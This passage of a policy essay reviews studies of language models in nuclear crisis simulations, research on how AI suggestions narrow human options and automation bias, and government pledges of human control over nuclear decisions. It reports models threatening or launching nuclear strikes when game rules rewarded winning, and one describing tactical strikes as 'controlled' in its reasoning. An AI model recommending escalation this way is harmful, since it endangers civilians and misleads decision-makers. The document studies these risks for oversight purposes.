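Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive. Claude threatened strategic strikes in 64 per cent of its games but never went further. GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation was moving tactical weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a limit of 12 to 20 turns, that median rose to between a threat against cities and a final warning, and GPT-5.2 won six of eight games.

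Payne acknowledged that the deadlines came with different stories, so time pressure may not be the only cause. In one deadline story, the players' government faced destruction and they had to consider all options. He also expected newer versions to replace the models soon, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when the paper appeared.

### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models on short scenarios with no opponent, territory or score. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to make the decision and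 adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent and 23 per cent of responses respectively. Picking at random would give 40 per cent. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses, and Claude never chose it. Gemini was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

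The repeated runs say more about option writing than these averages do.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

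If an officer built a menu by asking one of these models the same question five times and listing every different answer, the menu would contain a single option for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it would include both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini would produce a narrow menu and DeepSeek a wider one, but chance would determine much of what DeepSeek's menu contained. Jensen and colleagues report that 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer.

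The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a group of staff officers would agree more often. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

### One model under different rules

The benchmark makes language models look far more cautious than Payne's games do. Part of the gap comes from how each counts. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, and a single nuclear strike put the whole game in the nuclear column. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, independently, the chance of at least one use in 31 choices would be:

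1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the rules and text of the scenarios, since both studies tested GPT-5.2. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also tested it. In that study, a model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons. The model picks a number from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). A launch destroys the opponent, wins the game and brings no retaliation, and the model is told that the leadership expects to win. Touchent presented the contest as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching.

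| Test | Rules | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Single question with no score | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Crisis games without a deadline | Higher action gains territory | Reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of games |
| Crisis games with a deadline | The same, and the side behind at the deadline loses | Reached that level in every game |
| Board game | Launching always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

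A staff that looked at only one of these rows would badly misjudge the model. Other models responded differently to the same incentives. In Touchent's English-language runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched 90 per cent of the time when its side was losing and had no other way to win, and never when the sides were level or its own side was ahead.

### Wording, language and order

Touchent was mainly testing language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a side that was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. A follow-up kept the prompt in English but added an instruction about which language the model should reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The launch rate more than doubled with the English instruction, even though the model would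 presumably have reasoned in English anyway and the instruction added only a requirement to write out the analysis in full.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, but some answers did. In Sonnet's 30 English answers to the same situation, it launched in 1 of the 13 that used moral language and 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent notes that this does not establish a cause, since the model produced the reasoning and the decision together. The difference is still a reason to test whether adding expected civilian deaths to each option would change a model's choices.

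Framing also affects models' choices outside nuclear scenarios. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that in a simulated crisis over Greenland, a coercive framing made all eight models more escalatory, while one that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. Added text had a smaller effect in the CSIS benchmark, where Jensen and colleagues inserted sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

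The name of the country had a larger effect. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of responses advising North Korea and 10 per cent of those advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an informal test in which a model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, saving 1,000 of its own civilians and killing 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, both from the same company and generation. A leader's staff therefore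 could not assume that a test of one model applied to a closely related one, let alone to next year's version.

The order of the options mattered less, at least for escalation. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the list on every run. With five options, each position should get 20 per cent of picks if order has no effect, and the actual shares ranged from about 17 to 23 per cent. The team does not consider position a major concern. But on the arms control questions, which had two options, Llama picked whichever came second 65 per cent of the time. That is the share we would expect if it chose the second option regardless of content in 30 per cent of its answers. The effect would matter if one program generated a list of options and a model like Llama then ranked them.

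### When models write their own answers

A few researchers have let models answer freely. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), five models advised a US president during a crisis with China over Taiwan. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model, collected 20 answers in each, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Every model scored above 0.25, the level they took as a sign of some real difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also produced different advice, even with the temperature at zero.

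This inconsistency is a fault in a model that makes decisions, but it might be useful in one that drafts options, since 20 different answers could make a broad menu. The researchers' published example suggests less breadth than the score implies. Two GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, as high as the most inconsistent set in the study, but a president would probably see them as two versions of the same policy. Both recommended going to the United Nations, talking to China and strengthening the naval task force. One added withdrawing a damaged destroyer, and the other added letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

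In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. At first the models also set their own aims, and they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again found ways to avoid war. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

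League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They contrast their hypothesis, that a game's goals drive escalation, with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, described a similar puzzle to Politico, in a remark quoted by The Decoder, saying "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." The models did find ways to de-escalate in League and Dawson's first two versions, where they had no set goal, which is evidence against reading her remark to mean that models cannot de-escalate. Those two versions differ from Payne's games in allowing free-form moves and in setting no goals, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. All three of their versions allowed free-form moves, however, so that format did not prevent nuclear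 use once one side had the goal of winning.

Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above", and asked models that chose it for their own recommendation. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and in 28 of 72 responses on other subjects. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure with a fallback in reserve. On arms control, where the list offered only cooperation or refusal, all 14 alternatives proposed conditional cooperation. Only one of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element.

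### What these habits would do to a drafted list

None of these studies asked a model to write a menu of options for someone else. Writing a menu differs from choosing, because a model told to list five distinct options must include some that it would never pick. Claude refused to choose nuclear use in the benchmark, but it might still list it as an option.

The goal stated in the request would probably influence the options most. Staff officers rarely ask for options without stating an objective, and in League and Dawson's games, giving the models an objective led to nuclear use. A request for ways to "force a withdrawal" would invite mostly coercive options, while one for ways to "end the crisis with the alliance intact" would leave more room for a bargain.

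A machine-generated menu would most likely omit unconditional concessions, since no model made one in Payne's games, even when it was losing. Kennedy's advisers made a similar omission on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, when they overlooked a missile trade. Conditional offers are more likely to appear, since models proposed them unprompted when the benchmark's list was too crude. Nuclear threats would probably appear more often than nuclear strikes. A leader might find a threat easier to approve, but carrying it out could later seem necessary to keep it credible.

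A model would also write the description of each option. In one of the two games that accidents turned into all-out war, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described in its private reasoning as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". On a menu, those words would appear beside the option, and a leader short of time might read them before finding out how many weapons it involved.

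## Whether machine suggestions widen or narrow what people consider

A machine's suggestions usually affect advisers and staff before they affect a leader's choice. Most experiments on how people use such suggestions come from writing and design, where researchers can collect and compare hundreds of answers to the same question. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who got ideas from a language model produced work that readers rated higher, but their pieces were more alike. Later studies have often found the same pattern.

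### Better ideas that resemble one another

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write short metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. One group worked without AI. Another first received five metaphors from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received machine-written explanations of them. A separate panel of 351 people rated the results without knowing who had used AI.

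The researchers also measured how similar in meaning each metaphor was to the others its group wrote on the same topic. A higher score means the group's metaphors were more alike.

| | Native English writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideas first | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Own idea, then AI explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The AI's ideas raised ratings for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by about 5 points among native speakers, with no clear gain among non-native speakers. Individual writers did slightly better, but their work as a group was less varied. Non-native speakers' work was more varied than native speakers' work without the AI's ideas, but the difference became too small to detect once the AI supplied them. The test of whether the AI caused that change was inconclusive.

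Novelty ratings rose most for weak answers. Among native speakers, they rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, they rose only in the bottom fifth. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the worst answers in a pool but not the best, which fits the non-native speakers better than the native ones. For an option menu, the best answers matter more. The loss from omitting an action depends on how good the best listed action is, so improving the two worst options does not reduce it.

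A simulated crisis offers a little evidence that machine suggestions can widen what leaders consider. In December 2023 a human team and an AI each played the US National Security Council in a game about Taiwan. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the humans repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. It also credits the AI with broad and structured thinking, so a leader who heard from both would probably have had more options to choose from. But this was one game with an early model, and the organisers had doubts about its reliability. Payne's later games, with different models and rules, produced far more aggressive play.

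### How alike the models are

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that using several models would add little variety, because different models give similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one favourite comparison instead of two. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, and no other comparison appeared in more than 19 per cent. In a set of answers that the original team shared, 90.2 per cent used the river and only 3.3 per cent used the weaver.

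Schaeffer and colleagues still doubt the wider claim. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Jiang's team had counted two answers as converging when their similarity score passed a threshold, often 0.8. But between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed, simply because they answered the same question. Pairs of actual model answers passed two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Jiang's team also had no human answers for comparison. They had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

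Although the prompt asked for a single metaphor, 132 of the answers offered several, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. The models could produce unusual ideas but seldom offered one alone. This is encouraging for option menus, since a staff would normally ask for a list. But the favourite metaphor, the river, still appeared in about 60 per cent of the lists (calculated by subtraction).

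*IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting strategies could make individual ideas more novel, but that different models still produced similar ideas, which leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions. A staff that asked three models for crisis options could get three lists weighted towards the same kind of action.

Dong and Yakura's study includes the human comparison that Jiang's lacked. They gave three models a persona for each real writer, with details such as age, first language, education and politics. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had started from AI ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about three-quarters of the variety of people working without AI. Making the output more random increased variety only up to a point. One weaker model gained more variety this way, but about one word in seven of its output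 was gibberish.

That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a range of advisers by asking one model to answer as a diplomat, then an admiral, then a Treasury official. But it comes from one-line metaphors, and stronger models have appeared since.

### More options for each adviser, fewer for the group

A machine can lengthen every adviser's list of options while shortening the group's. In an invented example, four advisers each think of three options for a crisis, one that they all share and two that nobody else has. A language model then produces four options, the shared one and three that nobody had. If the advisers all replace their own lists with the model's, each goes from three options to four, but the group goes from nine different options to four.

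| | Options per adviser | Different options in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Each adviser works alone | 3 | 9 |
| Each starts from the machine's list and adds one | 5 | 8 |
| Each works alone, then adds the machine's list | 6 | 12 |

In the second row, each adviser has more options than before, so each could honestly report that the software had helped. But the group as a whole has lost four ideas and gained three. To notice this, someone would have to compare the lists with what the advisers would have written alone, which is hard to do in a crisis.

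The group loses options only because advisers stop thinking of some of their own. If each adviser had started from the machine's list and still thought of both their own options, the group would have had 12. With these figures, the group ends up with fewer options than it would have had without the list if advisers keep, on average, fewer than 1.25 of their two original ideas.

Agreement between advisers also becomes weaker evidence that a list is complete. Suppose an adviser working alone has a 50 per cent chance of missing a useful option. If four advisers think independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

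0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Now suppose all four rely on one machine that misses the option only 20 per cent of the time. The machine is better than any of them, but the group is three times as likely to overlook the option. Real advisers are less independent than this example assumes. Kennedy's list on the first morning of the Cuban missile crisis shrank to three kinds of attack without any software, so a machine's list would have had less variety to displace. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that heavy reliance on the same models could make people's reasoning, as well as their writing, more uniform. If so, advisers might become less independent even when they aren't using the software.

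### Whose list comes first

In the example, the advisers do best when they write their own lists before seeing the machine's. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested that order with 60 people who had to think of arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first.

The people who began alone finished with an average of 5.6 ideas, against 3.9 for those who began with the machine. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The ideas of people who used the machine from the start also overlapped more with its suggestions. But the variety within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups.

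Some of the gain may reflect effort, since the people who began alone spent about 24 per cent longer on the task (711 seconds against 575). They produced 0.47 ideas per minute and the others 0.41, a much smaller gap than in the total number of ideas. Qin and colleagues attribute the better results to a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership among people who had started with their own ideas.

Dong and Yakura's third group was much larger and kept nearly all its variety, but the AI in that group only explained metaphors that people had already written. The result shows that variety survives when people come up with ideas without a machine's suggestions, but not that they would hold on to their own ideas after seeing the machine's, as an adviser would have to.

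Even there, the machine affected the wording. When the researchers compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the third group's work was about as uniform as the work of people given AI ideas. Staff who thought up their own crisis options and had a model write them up could therefore keep the range of actions but lose differences in how the options were described. A risky strike and a cautious pause might be described in the same measured prose, which is a form of framing.

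Few studies can show how best to combine people's lists with a model's. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) found that the model alone generated the ideas in 46 of 61 studies, and that people and models both contributed in only 15.

### Whether people defer to the machine

Automation bias would narrow a list further by leading its readers to accept whatever the machine recommends. Researchers also study the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should follow it.

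Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both errors in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. After AI advice, people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

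Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers about as often for human advisers as for AI advisers, but nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they also did better in practice rounds and took the survey three years later.

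The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That probably overstates their distrust. The experiment had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of them came with AI advice, so 236 cadets would produce:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 trials

The researchers analysed 516, nearly all of them, so the 45 per cent seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Real distrust can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

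In the aircraft task, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice. People using software that opens with a recommended strike would have no chance to decide first, so the experiment may understate how much they would defer to it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real practice. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

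But the experiment compared the machine with human officers, and people can trust a machine less than a colleague while trusting both too much. They may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some software suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the targeting reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

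Other tests have found little effect in either direction. In experiments published by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no observable difference in strategy between players facing different levels of AI capability in crisis simulations.

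Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, remained under some human control and had international oversight. This is evidence that officers do not accept machine advice uncritically, though the survey recorded what they said, not how they would act on a recommendation.

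None of these results rules out anchoring, because the aircraft and targeting tasks asked for a choice between two answers. Suppose an adviser would have proposed a strike with two weapons, but after software recommends 20, the adviser rejects that number and proposes 12. In a test of whether people accept recommendations, this would count as independent judgement, even though the software's number raised the proposal by ten weapons. An adviser might similarly adjust a software estimate of deaths or of the chance of escalation but stay close to it.

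### Arguments about nuclear crises

Scholars disagree about whether generative AI would expand or restrict what leaders can imagine in a nuclear crisis. Holmes and Wheeler think a machine's detached analysis could help leaders see a crisis as their adversary does and find more room for restraint. That would help most with mutual concessions, the kind of option Kennedy's advisers were slow to consider.

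Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, suggest that an AI assistant could either widen or narrow what a group considers. They asked technology and regional experts to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. The assistant could challenge a plan the group already liked, or add options and so make the group less likely to settle on the first one discussed. But if people thought it knew everything, they might all drift towards its view; one participant compared having it in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

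At first, the AI's suggestions neither widened nor narrowed what the experts in the workshop considered. The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they took time to weigh its advice against that of the people present. This fits the Israeli finding that people want reasons before they trust a machine with a strike. It also suggests that delay is a more likely early problem than blind obedience, at least in a group with time to ask questions.

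Chivvis and Kavanagh raise a bureaucratic problem. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, and a system tends to reflect the assumptions of the people who build it. If the Pentagon's assistant were much better than the State Department's, military options might reach a president in more detail and with better estimates than diplomatic ones, which could tilt the menu toward them even if every agency contributed.

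Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry more about deference. They argue that language models imitate deliberation without being able to reflect or seek the truth, and that leaders who mistake the imitation for judgement may hand over decisions they should make themselves. Their description of the models is disputable, since a system that can prove theorems does more than produce plausible sentences. But their worry about leaders does not depend on that description, because leaders could find it even easier to justify deferring to a very capable model instead of thinking for themselves.

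Another argument is that if software keeps producing detailed simulations in which a crisis turns nuclear, planners may begin to expect that unlikely outcome and prepare mainly for it. Each side might then read the other's preparations as confirmation. The software would give staff more scenarios, but they would pay less attention to ways out of the crisis. So far this argument rests mostly on reasoning and fictional cases, not on observed behaviour.

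A longer list can also weaken restraint. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with Yuval Shany, observes that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only so many. He compares people who identify 100 targets a year with software that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every strike were lawful, the total destruction could be much greater. Machine planning could have a similar effect on nuclear menus by adding many more lawful strikes without adding any alternatives to striking.

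### From metaphors to a president's decision

Research on generating ideas hardly applies when a president has only minutes to decide, because he or she would most likely choose from preplanned options. Software could still affect which option appeared first and what estimates appeared beside it, so the experiments on deference and the problem of anchoring are more relevant.

These reassuring results may not apply well to a president's nuclear choices, though. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the machine's answer against a picture, and the Australian participants relied on their own senses. A president cannot look at a strike option and see whether it will end a war. The cadets were also training for a military career, whereas many of those likely to advise a president have barely encountered nuclear planning. If those advisers use chatbots every day without learning much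 about how chatbots fail, they could fall near the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people are easiest to sway.

A good record could make users of planning software more prone to error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If planning software had performed well through years of exercises, users would therefore trust it most just before its first real nuclear crisis, when that record would be least useful for judging its suggestions.

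The studies of writers are more useful for a crisis that lasts days, because staff in several departments would have time to draft options, perhaps with the same few models, and could choose whether to begin with their own ideas. But experts know much more about their subject than online volunteers know about metaphors for a messy room, so they may be less ready to drop their own ideas. They also argue with one another, while Dong and Yakura's writers worked alone. Discussion could recover ideas that the machine's suggestions had displaced, or it could spread the option the machine suggests most often faster.

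These studies also mostly measure variety by how far apart answers are in meaning, but a president needs options that lead to different outcomes. Two bombing plans with different targets and wording might score as varied, while a blockade that leaves room for talks and one that leads to an air strike in 72 hours might score as nearly identical. A president doesn't need dozens of options, so a narrower pool does harm only if it leaves out one that would have been worth choosing.

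If a current language model had been asked on the morning of 16 October 1962 for a full range of responses to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, it would almost certainly have listed a blockade and a private approach to Khrushchev. That would have improved on the three options Kennedy had when the morning meeting ended, all of which were attacks. With the longer list, McNamara might have argued for a blockade before that evening, or he might have left it among ten or so options without arguing for it.

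## Promises of human control and proposals for checking who wrote the list

Governments have promised several times since 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Most of these promises cover the order to use the weapons, and few cover who or what wrote the options. If a language model had drafted Kennedy's options during the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, a person would still have made the decision to blockade Cuba.

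### What the promises cover

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), contains the broadest promise. The three governments said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A list of strikes informs the president's decision, so on an ordinary reading "informing" covers drafting it. But the governments did not say which actions are "critical" or how much a person has to do to be involved, so an officer who glances at a machine's shortlist and forwards it might count. The paper is a policy statement, not a treaty, and does not mention AI.

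The United States has not always repeated that wording. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included it as a best practice, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme.

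On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan describes this non-binding agreement as covering both authorising and executing a launch, but the quoted words mention only the decision. A president could comply with that wording while choosing from a list written entirely by software.

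US law has a similar gap at the stage when options are drafted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, Congress stated in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. That principle applies once the president has chosen, so software could write every option without breaching it, as long as people carried out the order.

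The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. This covers software that drafts strike options only if the software counts as part of an NC3 system. US doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, lists planning as one of the five functions of nuclear command and control, and planning includes developing and modifying plans for nuclear use. Software that writes strike options should therefore be covered, but a language model that summarises intelligence for the planners might not be.

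The resolution's preamble comes closer to addressing slanted menus, with a warning about "induced distortions in decision-making environments". But the Assembly specifically asked nuclear states to rule out only AI that would "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Software that drafts a list of options doesn't initiate decisions, so this request wouldn't cover it, whatever options it left out.

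The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not legally binding. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States, Britain and France said the text ignored AI's possible benefits for NC3, and that Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Neither of these objections was to human control itself. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which its delegation said could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Resolution 80/23 credits the "informing and executing" promise only to France and Britain, although the United States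 had signed the same paper.

Diplomats have added little since. InDepthNews reports that negotiators at the 2026 NPT conference dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command that only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The conference then became the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. At talks on military AI in Geneva, many participants said that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, but most of the discussion was about conventional war (Arms Control Association, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

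Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the progress on such pledges "modest". They also say that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The pledges are therefore much clearer about the launch order, which no government is known to want to hand over to AI, than about the kinds of staff work where AI is spreading.

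### Disclosing where AI was used

Shanahan argues that US leaders should, at a minimum, require staff to disclose any use of generative AI (systems, such as language models, that produce new text or images) in assessments that support the development of nuclear courses of action. He worries less about software inside the nuclear system than about a chatbot used elsewhere, whose output ends up in an intelligence summary and then in a strike plan without anyone noting where it came from.

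A declaration could be one line beside each option stating which model the staff used, what they asked it to do and who checked the result. The president could read four such lines in under a minute. Most of the work would come earlier, because analysts would have to keep the note in each time somebody condenses a report. In a crisis lasting days, an adviser could also ask to see the original request. Shanahan thinks there may be no time for such questions in a crisis, so he wants the military and intelligence agencies to study beforehand how AI outputs could reach nuclear decisions, and to share the results with senior leaders.

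He considered the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis on which a nuclear decision might rest. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the case for disclosure applies even to very good models, because their output still depends on the question they are given. "How do we destroy the launchers?" leads to a different list from "how do we protect the port?"

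A label disclosing the use of a language model would be uninformative if nearly every assessment had involved one at some point. A rule limited to generative AI would also miss older planning software and ordinary scoring programs. In the port example, the weight given to a wider war determined whether the ultimatum appeared on the screen, and that weight could be set in a spreadsheet. A better rule would require staff to declare any software that generated, removed or ranked options.

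Leaders may also use the AI label selectively, ignoring it on options they like and using it as an excuse to reject options they dislike. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. Participants thought people would trust an AI's output when it agreed with them and set it aside when it didn't. One said of the simulation's model, "we didn't know what it was optimising for", but few groups described stopping to ask. The label's wording matters too, since the West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser when told it had been through extensive testing.

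In the third run of the simulation, before the group discussed its choice, the software flagged points where bias might enter but made no recommendation. An option menu could include a similar prompt, such as a note that all the options shown are strikes. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants thought of the exercise but no measured change in their decisions, so it is still unclear whether such warnings work.

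### Keeping a record of discarded options

A disclosure label shows that software helped write the list, but not which options it removed. To find that out, the staff would need a record of every discarded option and the reason for dropping it. Saving this record automatically takes almost no effort, but reading it is difficult.

The port example began with 400 candidates, 360 of them strikes, and ended with three on the screen. Under the rule that counted only launchers destroyed, all three were strikes, so the record would hold 397 discarded options, of which 40 were not strikes. Suppose five of those 40 deserved the commander's attention, and a reviewer has time to read 40 entries, at a minute each. If the reviewer picks them at random from the whole record, the chance of coming across at least one of the five is:

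1 − (357/397 × 356/396 × 355/395 × 354/394 × 353/393) ≈ 41%

If the reviewer instead sorts the record by kind and reads the 40 non-strikes, they find all five in the same 40 minutes, so a record in the wrong order is a weak check.

Even 40 minutes is far too long for a president facing incoming missiles. There might be time for a single line that names the best discarded option of a different kind and gives the reason, such as "Blockade: removed because it takes a week to set up and the limit is 48 hours." The president could then ask whether the limit is necessary. For preplanned options, reviewers could spend days going through the whole record in peacetime.

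The president should probably not be the main reader. Some options are left off the menu because they are unlawful, and showing them to a leader, even marked as rejected, would partly undo the lawyers' work. A legal officer or inspector could read those entries instead.

The record would also omit any option the software never produced. COA-GPT had no command for withdrawal, so a log of its rejected plans would contain no withdrawals and no reason for their absence. A complete record has to include the list of permitted actions, the instructions and the scoring rule. It also has to include every run, because staff who disliked the first list could reword the request until they got one they preferred, then file only that one.

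### A second list from someone else

An independent second list can include options the first drafters never considered. Kaysen did something like this in 1961, when he sketched a raid that was not in SIOP-62. On 20 October 1962 Kennedy had separate drafts for a blockade and an air strike, but those came from a group that had been arguing together for days.

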